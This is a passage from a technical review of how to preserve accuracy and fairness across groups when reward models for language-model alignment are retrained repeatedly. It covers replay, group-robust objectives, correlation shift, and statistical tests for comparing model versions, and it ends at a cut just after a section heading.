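CPPO, from 2024, provides the main measurement on an actual reward model. As described earlier, a weight penalty roughly halved the accuracy it lost on an old topic. Zhang and colleagues also tested what happened to the policy, using a larger reward model as the judge:

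| Training on the new topics | Judge's score lost on the old topic | Final score on all topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 0.144 | 2.50 |
| New data only, weight penalty on the reward model | 0.080 | 2.61 |
| All data, both models retrained | 0.061 | 2.67 |
| CPPO | −0.161 (a gain) | 3.21 |

The final scores in the first three rows differ by less than the reported variation, so they provide little evidence that protecting the reward model alone produced a better policy. CPPO also changes policy training, placing the most emphasis on preserving the old policy's behaviour on high-scoring responses and giving less weight to responses that are both unlikely and low-scoring. But its policy was already ahead after the first topic, at 3.18 compared with 2.63, so forgetting less does not explain most of its final lead.

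In *COPF*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on three tasks in turn, keeping 1% of the old data and applying an output penalty to those examples. The version of COPF that best retained earlier tasks gained 0.006 on them, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a replay method lost 0.019 and a weight penalty lost 0.027. A second version lost 0.021, so the advantage depended on how the method assigned rewards to ranked responses.

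A newer method, *LifeAlign*, combines replay with a filter on each update. The filter removes the weakest components of the weight change, which it treats as noise, and halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier updates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the method on six preference tasks in sequence. The table shows the average change, in points, on the earlier tasks by the end of training.

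| Method | Change on earlier tasks |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | −13.4 |
| Weight penalty | −8.8 |
| CPPO | −8.4 |
| Replay | −4.5 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 |

These figures average a language model's ratings with two measures of word overlap, which predict human preferences poorly. On the ratings alone, the model trained with the weight penalty lost 11.8 points and the model trained without protection lost 9.2. The model with the penalty still finished with the higher rating, 46.2 compared with 39.7, because it had learned the tasks better. A small loss can therefore mean that a model learned little to begin with.

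Recent work on language models supports replay more strongly. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that learning new facts lowered models' general performance by 2.4 points with replay and by 28.1 without it. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying examples that the model generated itself also prevented forgetting, and penalising changes in outputs worked slightly better than ordinary training on the replayed text. However, *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that even replaying all the old data can fail to prevent forgetting.

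Training only a small adapter is another way to limit changes. *FLoRA* (2025) uses this approach to adapt robots' reward models to new human preferences without losing the old ones. In Puri and Prakash's politeness experiment, training an adapter led to about half as many errors as training all the weights, but the average margin still collapsed. To test their explanation, Puri and Prakash propose adding a penalty for shrinking margins. The penalty might also work as a remedy, but they have not tried it.

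The tests of CPPO, COPF and LifeAlign all separate old data from new by topic or task, so we can only infer that these methods would help protect groups of people. One concern is that random sampling can drop a small group entirely. If a group supplied 50 old pairs and a developer keeps a random 1% of the data, there is about a 60% chance that none of the group's pairs remain. Keeping a minimum number of pairs from each group would avoid this. Replay also preserves outdated preferences and, if the old model generated or labelled the examples, that model's biases.

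## Training methods that limit gaps between groups

Replay and weight penalties preserve what a reward model learned earlier, even if that model served some groups poorly. To limit a gap between groups, a developer has to include the groups in the training objective and choose a goal. The goal could be one model that is equally accurate for everyone, the best result for the worst-served group, or separate models for different people. Researchers have tested these methods on preference data only in single rounds of training, so any claim about how they behave under repeated retraining is an inference.

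### What the objective should achieve

In the earlier example, group A supplies 90% of the labels and prefers style S in 80% of pairs, while group B prefers it in 20%. For this example, the table shows the average probability that the best-fitting reward model gives to the responses each group's members chose.

| Aim | Probability given to S | A's choices | B's choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
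| Lowest average loss | 74% | 64% | 36% |
| Same average for both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest loss for the worst-served group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate model for each group | 80% for A, 20% for B | 68% | 68% |

A single model that receives no information about who is asking can close this gap only by scoring the styles equally. B then gains 14 points and A loses 14, and because A supplies most of the labels, the average over all labels falls from 62% to 50%.

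The best argument for equal accuracy is that one reward model affects everyone's answers, so it shouldn't be less reliable for some people because of their religion or dialect. An auditor can also easily check the accuracy gap between groups. But a developer can close the gap by making the model worse for the better-served group, and may have to if members of the other group disagree more among themselves.

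Protecting the worst-served group avoids levelling down, which means making one group worse off only to narrow the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues base their version on the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person. However, the rule allows any loss to a large group in exchange for even the smallest gain to a worse-off one.

Separate models give the best result in the table because A and B no longer have to share a ranking. However, the developer must know which group each user belongs to, and each model learns from less data. A fifth of A's choices go against A's usual style, so a group model can still mispredict what members of the group prefer. A separate model for each user would avoid this stereotyping, but it would have even less data, and Keswani and colleagues found that such models predict inconsistent people poorly.

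None of these aims distinguishes taste from prejudice. Suppose most members of both A and B prefer stories in which the criminals come from a third group. A reward model that learns this preference can be equally accurate for A and B. If only a small group holds the prejudice, worst-group training may give the prejudice extra weight, and a separate model for that group would reproduce it. A developer therefore also needs a rule about content, such as requiring that a response's score stay the same when a name in it is changed. That rule will reduce the reward model's agreement with some people, and someone has to decide when overriding their preferences is justified.

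### Constraints on average agreement

Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), the method that Choi and colleagues propose, pursues the first aim. It solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\phi$, $C$ lists how far the model violates each fairness constraint, and $\lambda$ sets a price for each violation. Training alternates between fitting the reward model at the current prices and raising the price of any constraint that the model still violates.

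The constraints limit the three measures that Choi and colleagues define, comparing each group with a reference group (group 1). Demographic parity requires $|q_1-q_i|\le\gamma_i$, where $q_i$ is the average probability the model gives to the responses group $i$ preferred and $\gamma_i$ is a tolerance the developer chooses. Equalised odds applies this test separately to pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. The paper's "counterfactual fairness" applies it separately for each value of a permitted attribute, so "conditional parity" is a clearer name.

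Comparing each group only with a reference group keeps the number of constraints manageable. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine combined groups, which need 8 comparisons instead of 36. But two groups that are each within 3 points of the reference group can still be 6 points apart.

Each training pair needs a label for the sensitive attribute, and conditional parity also requires a label for the permitted attribute. The trained model can run without these labels, but it then ranks the same two responses the same way for everyone.

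FARO constrains average probabilities rather than accuracy, because accuracy changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient. The gap in average probabilities is not always an upper bound on the gap in accuracy, although Choi and colleagues state that it is. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a probability of 60% in every pair from group A. For group B, it gives the chosen response 80% in two-thirds of pairs and 20% in the rest. Both averages are 60%, yet accuracy is 100% for A and 67% for B. Equalised odds also permits a large accuracy gap, because a model can be equally confident for both groups when it is right, and equally confident when it is wrong, but be right far more often for one of them.

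The paper bounds the remaining violation, with high probability, by the sum of three errors. The first comes from imperfect fitting. The second comes from stopping after $T$ updates to the penalty weights, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The third is sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs from the smallest group. More computing can reduce the first two, but halving the third takes four times as many pairs from that group. With 50 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the method could correct a gap that is only noise. The proof also assumes convexity, which large neural networks lack.

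Choi and colleagues also prove that a fair reward model produces a policy at least as fair as the one an ordinary reward model would produce, apart from a small slack. This result depends on how one measures fairness. With a small $\beta$, the best policy mostly follows the reward model's rankings. In the example with equal averages, it would almost always write the response that A's members prefer, but it would write the response that B's members prefer only about two-thirds of the time.

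The team trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models. The reward models then chose answers to BBQ questions that didn't give enough evidence to pick a person. The table shows BBQ's bias score, where zero means no bias towards stereotypes.

| Starting model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Conditional parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
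| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Accuracy on these questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 points, so reducing bias did not lower it much. In another test, the reward models chose the best of ten responses to prompts about different identities. Compared with ordinary generation, toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.19 for Gemma with equalised odds. It fell by at most 0.08 for Phi-3 and 0.04 for Qwen.

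The BBQ comparison uses the original language model as its baseline, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints. A reward model trained on PRISM without constraints might also have reduced the bias. BBQ also doesn't measure agreement with the members of each group. The paper reports that the constrained models reduced violations of the three fairness measures by 0.05 to 0.55, but its main results don't include the size of the gaps that remained.

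### Making scores more even

Li and colleagues, whose audit found gaps on PRISM, also tested a way to repair an existing reward model. Their method, FaRM, uses pairs of answers to the same controversial question, written from the perspectives of different groups. It takes pairs that the reward model scored very differently and minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1)-r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2.$$

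The first term pulls the two scores together, and the second keeps the parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta^{(0)}$. The developer needs to know which group each answer represents, but doesn't need new preference labels.

In the table, the agreement gap is the largest difference between groups in their agreement with the reward model, averaged over the audit's attributes. The other columns show accuracy on four parts of a general benchmark.

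| Reward model | Agreement gap (points) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B, original | 5.9 | 94.4 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2B, repaired | 3.4 | 88.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3B, original | 5.5 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3B, repaired | 3.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

The gap shrinks by more than 40%, but accuracy falls by 3 to 11 points. Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise, which seems to understate the loss for the Llama model.

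The gap may also have shrunk partly because the model lost accuracy. A reward model that ranked responses at random would agree with every group about half the time, so it would have almost no gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if $\lambda$ is zero, giving every response the same score is an optimal solution. But they also report better agreement for groups that the original model served poorly, which suggests that the repair did more than add noise.

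Their other measure of success is weaker. The average squared difference between paired scores fell by about 85%, but multiplying every score by 0.4 would reduce it nearly as much without changing any ranking. The team also used the test data to choose the best value of $\lambda$, so the reported results are somewhat optimistic.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward fairness" to mean evenness across any types of data, not only between groups of people. The types could be long and short responses, for example, or prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from the usual concern with social bias, though it treats social bias as one possible case.

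Their methods need no group labels. They treat the margins $a_1,\ldots,a_n$ of the training pairs as a resource to share out, and measure evenness with a family of functions that includes

$$F(a)=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

For two pairs, $F$ is 2 when the margins are 1 and 1, and 1.6 when they are 3 and 1. Let $U$ be the average log-likelihood of the preference labels, which ordinary training maximises. The first method, Fairness Regularization, maximises $U+\alpha F$, where $\alpha$ sets the importance of evenness. The second, Fairness Coefficient, maximises $U F^{\gamma}$. With this $F$, $\gamma$ must be negative for the product to favour evenness, because $U$ is negative.

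Neither method reduced accuracy much. On the main test set, the reward models trained with these methods were 73.6% and 74.0% accurate, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary model. Their scores for helpfulness and harmlessness data were closer together than the ordinary model's, as were their scores for more and less stereotypical sentences. They also selected better responses from a policy's samples.

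These results don't establish that the models agree equally well with different groups of people. Equal margins can also be wrong. If 95% of people prefer one response in one pair and 55% do in another, the correct margins are about 2.9 and 0.2. Making them more equal would cause the policy to favor the preferred response too strongly in the close case or too weakly in the clear one.

### Protecting the worst-served group

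Hashimoto and colleagues' worst-case objective, from the work on departing users, protects groups that the developer can't identify. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that each pair comes with a group label. They train a policy directly on preferences by solving

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;L(\pi;D_g),$$

where $D_g$ contains the pairs from group $g$. They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which is also the usual abbreviation of an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

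Each group starts with a weight. When training draws a pair from a group, it raises that group's weight according to the loss on the pair, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and updates the policy with a step size that depends on the group's weight. Groups that build up larger losses therefore get more influence. The method also corrects for group size, so a small group keeps its influence even though training draws its pairs less often. Each prompt includes the group label, so the policy can learn different answers for different groups.

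Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-group training on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in each country, and the rejected response was another answer drawn at random. Over five runs, the worst-served country had a lower loss and higher accuracy with worst-group training than with ordinary training, and the differences between countries were smaller.

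Worst-group training gave the most weight to the two countries the model had served worst from the start, apparently Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most questions of the five countries, so giving more weight to small groups would not have helped it. Worst-group training also beat weighting by group size in simulations, most clearly when the groups differed in both size and preferences. But the training used only each country's most popular answer, which hides disagreement within countries, so a minority inside Japan gained no protection.

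Ramesh and colleagues found that minimizing the worst-group loss gave no significant advantage when groups were balanced and equally hard to learn. They also warn that it can lower average performance, and offer a version that balances the worst-group loss against the average loss.

Another problem arises when one group's members disagree more than another's. Suppose 90% of group C agree on each of their pairs, but only 60% of group D agree on theirs, and the two groups ask about different topics. Even a perfect model has a loss of about 0.67 for D and 0.33 for C. In principle, the objective is satisfied once D's loss reaches 0.67, even if the model gives the responses most of C prefer a probability of only 51%. Comparing each group's loss with its lowest possible loss would solve this, but the developer would have to estimate how much each group's members agree.

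MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues developed, doesn't need group labels, but it needs to know which annotator supplied each pair. It starts with several reward models and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

Policy training then updates a single policy, shared by all groups, to raise its average score under whichever group's reward model currently gives it the lowest average. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that accurate reward models for every group don't by themselves determine what a shared policy should do.

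In the main experiment, the clustering sorted 60 simulated annotators into the correct two groups after four iterations. The table shows how often the trained policy beat the starting model, judged by the preferences of the group that was the minority in the unbalanced data.

| Training | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
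| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

The other group also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF than under either alternative. But the clustering used equal numbers of annotators from each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The gain over that row is 8 points on one data set and 2 to 3 on the others, which could be noise in a test with 50 prompts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the clustering would find a group that made up only a tenth of the annotators.

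A smaller test shows that the method works best when groups' preferences don't conflict. Among simulated readers of film reviews, 80% wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, and 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A single reward model led to positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. If one group had wanted long reviews and the other short ones, no single review could have satisfied both.

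Retraining would add another difficulty because the clusters are based on people's choices and can change with each round of feedback. A person might move to a different cluster, and a shrinking group might merge into a larger one. A developer would need to follow the same annotators across rounds to know whether a group's treatment had improved or its members had merely changed clusters.

Later work tries to make worst-group training more practical. *MPO* (2025) cites practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and instead combines different preferences in a post-processing step. *STaR-DRO* (2026) limits how much extra weight a group can receive when the model performs poorly on it. It warns that preference data usually contain few examples per group, so reweighting every group can amplify noise. Its experiments use ordinary supervised training, and it suggests preference training as a possible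 extension.

### Why a constraint can fail in the next round

Fairness constraints apply to the data used in training, and those data can become outdated. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, study this problem in classifiers. For a label $y$ and a group $z$, each with two values, they measure the link between them as

$$c=P(y=1\mid z=1)-P(y=1\mid z=0).$$

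If the overall shares of each label and each group stay fixed, $c$ is proportional to the correlation between label and group. A correlation shift occurs when this correlation differs between training and use.

Roh and colleagues use the standard definition of demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions for both groups. The stronger the link between group and label in the data, the more accuracy a classifier must lose to meet this requirement. If the link then weakens, a classifier that was fair on its training data can become unfair without regaining the lost accuracy.

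A constraint on the group accuracy gap can fail in a similar way. Preference pairs have no natural positive label, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so here the label records whether the person preferred the more detailed response. Suppose an unconstrained reward model is right 85% of the time when people prefer the detailed response and 65% of the time when they prefer the shorter one, regardless of group.

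In the first round, members of group A prefer the detailed response in 75% of their pairs, and members of group B prefer it in 25% of theirs. The model is therefore 80% accurate for A and 70% accurate for B. The developer then requires equal accuracy for the two groups. Because the model can tell the groups apart by topic or dialect, training brings both to 75%. It lowers accuracy by 5 points on A's pairs and raises it by 5 points on B's, whichever response the member prefers.

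By the next round, users ask different questions, and each group prefers the detailed response in half of its pairs. The table shows what happens if neither model changes.

| Reward model | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1, unconstrained | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Round 1, constrained | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Round 2, unconstrained | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
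| Round 2, constrained | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The correction that removed the gap in round 1 creates one in round 2, this time in B's favour. If the groups are the same size, average accuracy is 75% in every row.

Retraining with the same constraint on the new pairs alone would solve the problem, but pooling them with old pairs would leave part of it unsolved. If the developer combines equal numbers of pairs from both rounds, A's members prefer the detailed response in 62.5% of the pooled pairs and B's in 37.5%. A model adjusted to be equally accurate for both groups on that mixture would still be 5 points more accurate for B on current pairs. Pooling gave the best results in Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds, but the prompts and the judge's preferences stayed the same throughout.

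Roh and colleagues propose resampling the old data before imposing the constraint. They estimate the new link between label and group from a small sample of recent labels and group memberships. They then choose proportions for the four combinations of label and group that match this estimate while staying as close as possible to the old proportions. Any existing fair training method can then use the resampled data.

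In one test on artificial data, the link was half as strong in use as in training. With an existing fairness method, the largest difference between one group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate was 4.8 points, and resampling reduced it to 0.3. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the difference fell from 3.8 to 2.7 points. Balancing the data as fully as possible with a standard method, without regard to the new link, raised the difference to 9.4 points. The aim should therefore be to match the current data, even if some of the link remains.

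The team also trained on US income data from the 1990s and tested on data from the 2010s. From a sample of 1,000 recent records, they estimated the link at 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147, and resampling again worked better than the fairness methods alone. In other tests, resampling still helped when the estimate was moderately wrong. All these experiments used logistic regression, which is much simpler than a reward model.

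Applying the remedy to preference data would require knowing which feature of the responses to track. The feature whose link to preference changes might be detail, tone, dialect or political content. Small groups are again the hardest case, because with only 50 recent pairs from a group, the estimated share that favours the detailed response has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Worst-group methods have a similar weakness. *TPO* (2026) points out that they vary the weights of the groups but treat each group's own data as fixed, so they don't explicitly allow for changes in its prompts or preferences. *TPO* therefore adds further levels of protection to direct preference training, and *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses uncertainty about each group's data in machine learning more generally. A model prepared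 for many possible changes will usually fit the current data less closely. A developer who can collect fresh labels from every group in each round needs this protection less.

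## Testing a retrained reward model before it is used

Fairness constraints and worst-group training can only fit the data available at the time, so a developer has to test each new version of a reward model before training a policy against it. The tests compare the new version with the old one, mostly by adapting single-version audit methods and standard statistics.

### Two versions, two test sets

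The comparison uses a frozen test set, which is a fixed collection of labelled pairs that every version scores, and a fresh test set of newly labelled pairs from current prompts, responses and people. Neither may overlap with the training data. Scoring both sets with both versions gives four accuracies, and their pattern helps to explain what retraining did, as these invented results show:

| Old version, frozen set | New version, frozen set | Old version, fresh set | New version, fresh set | Likely explanation |
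| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 79% | 75% | 79% | Real improvement, with no visible shift |
| 75% | 75% | 68% | 74% | The data shifted and the new version adapted |
| 75% | 69% | 68% | 74% | The new version adapted but forgot, or the frozen labels are out of date |
| 75% | 75% | 68% | 68% | The data shifted and retraining didn't help |
| 75% | 80% | 68% | 68% | The new version fits the frozen set too closely, perhaps because similar pairs leaked into training |
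| 75% | 70% | 68% | 64% | The update did damage everywhere |

Comparing two versions on the same set is safer than comparing one version on two sets. The old version's drop from 75% to 68% could come from a shift in the data, but people may also agree less about the fresh pairs. Having several people label a sample from each set would show how much of the drop comes from lower agreement.

The third row is the hardest to interpret. The new version may do worse on the frozen set because retraining erased something useful, or because people have changed their minds since they labelled those pairs. To find out which, a developer can ask the original annotators to relabel a random sample of the frozen pairs. If they mostly repeat their old answers, retraining caused the drop.

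A fresh test set changes the prompts, the responses and the annotators at once. To separate these changes, testers can build an intermediate set in which the current policy answers the frozen prompts and the original annotators label the responses. If the old reward model's accuracy also falls on this set, the change in responses is a likely cause.

The same four accuracies are needed for each group. In this invented example, group A supplies 80% of the pairs:

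| | Old version, frozen set | New version, frozen set | Old version, fresh set | New version, fresh set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 76% | 77% | 69% | 76% |
| Group B | 72% | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| All pairs | 75.2% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 74.0% |

The bottom row shows a gain of almost 6 points on current data (the fresh set) and a loss of less than half a point on old data (the frozen set), but nearly all of the gain went to group A. Group B gained 1 point on the fresh set and lost 6 on the frozen set, so the developer should have B's frozen pairs relabelled before deciding anything.

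### Why average scores mislead

If the average score rises from 1.2 to 3.5 after retraining, the new version may be no better. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the average can shift without any improvement. Retraining can also stretch or shrink all the margins between scores. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, harmless politeness training shrank them about 12-fold. Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoid comparing raw margins between models because the scale can change in this way.

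Pair accuracy doesn't have this problem. If $m_i$ is the margin in favour of the response people preferred in pair $i$, accuracy is the share of the $n$ pairs with $m_i>0$. For pairs with no right answer, such as the same reply in two dialects, Ghazaryan and Dönmez use the log-odds

$$\log\frac{\hat p_a}{\hat p_b},$$

where $\hat p_a$ and $\hat p_b$ are the shares of pairs in which each variant scores higher. A 60–40 split gives 0.41. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes neither measure.

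The size of the margins affects the policy, but accuracy does not measure it. To compare versions, a developer can divide each version's margins by their standard deviation on the same reference pairs. If the standardised margins shrink for one group's preferred style, that is an early warning, even if no ranking has changed yet.

Calibration checks whether the predicted probabilities match people's choices. For each pair, the model gives its higher-scored response a probability $\sigma(|m_i|)$ between 50% and 100%. After sorting the pairs into bins by this probability, a developer can calculate the expected calibration error:

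$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average predicted probability, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of those pairs in which people preferred the same response as the model. A margin of 2.4 predicts 92% agreement, but a margin of 0.2, one-twelfth as large, predicts only 55%, so a model whose margins have shrunk can be badly calibrated even if it ranks every pair correctly. Dividing all the margins by one number, fitted on separate labelled pairs, corrects this.

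That correction can hide a difference between groups. Suppose the model predicts 80% for every pair, and people agree with it in 85% of group A's pairs and 65% of group B's. If A supplies three-quarters of the pairs, overall agreement is exactly 80% and the calibration looks perfect, even though the model is underconfident by 5 points for A and overconfident by 15 points for B.

Wolf and colleagues compare whole distributions of scores. They used the method to compare their small reward models with the judge, but it also works for two versions. Each model's scores are first standardised by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If one version's scores are $aR+b$, with $a>0$, and the other's are $R$, the standardised scores are identical. With standardised scores $u_1,\ldots,u_n$ and $v_1,\ldots,v_n$, an unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)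 is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(u_i,u_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(v_i,v_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(u_i,v_j),$$

where $k(u,v)=e^{-(u-v)^2/2\ell^2}$ measures how close two scores are and $\ell$ sets the scale. The result is near zero when the distributions match and grows as they diverge.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the MMD fell early in policy training and then rose again, most rapidly in the first round. Average scores can miss this kind of disagreement among the highest-scoring responses, which affect the policy most.

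The MMD has limits as a release test:

- It ignores which response received which score. If three responses score −1, 0 and 1 and retraining changes these to 1, 0 and −1, the ranking has reversed but the distribution is the same. A developer should also report the share of pairs that the two versions rank differently.
- Standardising removes one overall shift, but not the separate constant for each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score first keeps harmless changes in these constants from raising an alarm.
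- Both versions score the same responses, so the two samples aren't independent and the usual significance test doesn't apply. Randomly swapping the versions' standardised scores, one prompt at a time, shows how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce.

A developer can detect prompt shift by applying the same formula to numerical representations of old and new prompts. The formula can't detect preference drift without labels, because the prompts and responses may look exactly as they did before.

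### How many pairs each group needs

Suppose a group's accuracy falls from 70% to 66%. A developer wants to detect a fall of this size 80% of the time (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version scores its own random sample of pairs, the number needed per version is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$, $z_\beta=0.84$, $p_1=0.70$ and $p_2=0.66$, this comes to about 2,130 pairs.

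Scoring the same pairs with both versions is much more efficient, because most verdicts don't change and only the changed ones carry information about the difference. Let $b$ be the share of pairs that turn from right to wrong and $c$ the share that turn from wrong to right. Then

$$n=\frac{\Big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{b+c}+z_\beta\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\Big)^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

If retraining changes 7% of verdicts from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, about 490 pairs are enough to detect the drop in accuracy. The significance test for this is McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs that changed in each direction. Mire and colleagues used it to compare accuracy on the same pairs in two dialects.

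The saving depends on how similar the two versions are. If the net loss is still 4 points and 17% of verdicts change, about the same share as between the retrained copies that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared, the test needs about 830 pairs.

One person often supplies many pairs, which makes the sample less informative. With $k$ pairs per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between changes in the same person's verdicts, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of about $1+(k-1)\rho$. For 10 pairs per person and a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises from 490 pairs to about 710, which would come from 71 people.

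A group with only 50 pairs is too small for this test. If 10% of the verdicts change and all five go from right to wrong, the exact two-sided p-value is still 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Finding no significant loss in such a group is therefore almost no evidence about whether the new version is worse.

### False alarms across groups and updates

Testing nine groups at each of twelve updates makes 108 tests. If no group's accuracy changes, about 5.4 of them will still be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.6%. With two-sided tests, about half of the false alarms will look like improvements.

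Holm's correction, which Mire and colleagues applied across their 17 models, limits the chance of any false alarm within one update to 5%. The developer compares the smallest of the nine p-values with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. At the strictest threshold, detecting the 4-point loss takes about 810 pairs per group instead of 490.

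Over twelve updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 46%. Spreading the 5% over all 108 tests would lower that chance to 5%, but the strictest test would then need about 1,170 pairs per group. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

Retesting may be more practical. If a group shows a significant loss, the developer collects new pairs from that group, tests again, and acts only if the loss is significant both times. The developer would then act on a false loss about once in 15 years of monthly updates. But a real 4-point loss would be significant in both tests only 64% of the time, so this rule suits groups for which a moderate loss can wait until the next update.

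### Rewording the same pairs

An accurate reward model may rely on wording that happens to go with good answers in the test data. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by changing RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking. One paraphrase changed "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Other changes added typing errors, extra quotation marks or irrelevant web links.

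The mathematics pairs were flawed because correct solutions always put the final answer in a box and wrong ones always put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of seven scalar models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who chooses between versions by their scores on one fixed set could therefore choose the wrong version.

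Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase by penalizing the squared difference between the two scores. The table compares this model with one trained without the penalty. "Reworded" is the average accuracy over all the changes that apply to each category.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, reworded | With penalty, original | With penalty, reworded |
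| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the accuracy drop on both chat categories and also helped against changes unlike paraphrasing. On safety, it reduced the drop from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the model with the penalty was less accurate both before and after rewording. A release test should therefore compare the two versions' accuracy on reworded pairs as well as their accuracy drops.

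Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, use a more sensitive measure. For each pair, they calculate how much rewording lowers the model's predicted probability for the preferred response, which can reveal a weakness before any ranking flips. They divide the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls to get an effect size. For the p-value, they randomly flip the signs of the individual falls $B$ times and count how many times, $c$, the test statistic is at least as large as the real one:

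$$p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

A model fails only if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a tolerance that the user chooses.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on ten kinds of change, five to prompts and five to responses. On chat, performance fell significantly for 20 models when synonyms replaced words in the responses, and for 22 when the responses were in another language. The paper's text says 21 models failed on both prompt and response changes, but its table shows significant falls on both for 15 models and on at least one for 22. Models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, where judgements are more subjective.

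Some of these falls may be reasonable. For example, if a user writes in English and both replies are in another language, people may also care less which is better. A developer should have people relabel a sample of the reworded pairs before treating every fall as an error.

A reward model's failures on reworded data seem to affect the policies trained with it. Zang and colleagues used each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train two 8-billion-parameter policies, one on ordinary data and one on reworded data. The higher the reward model's measured risk, the less often the policy trained on reworded data beat the one trained on ordinary data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes probably strengthened the correlation, and GPT-5, rather than people, judged the responses.

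The sign-flipping test can also compare the old and new versions on the same pairs. Each version needs recalibrating first, or a harmless change in the scale of the margins will look like lost confidence.

### Dialect and group markers

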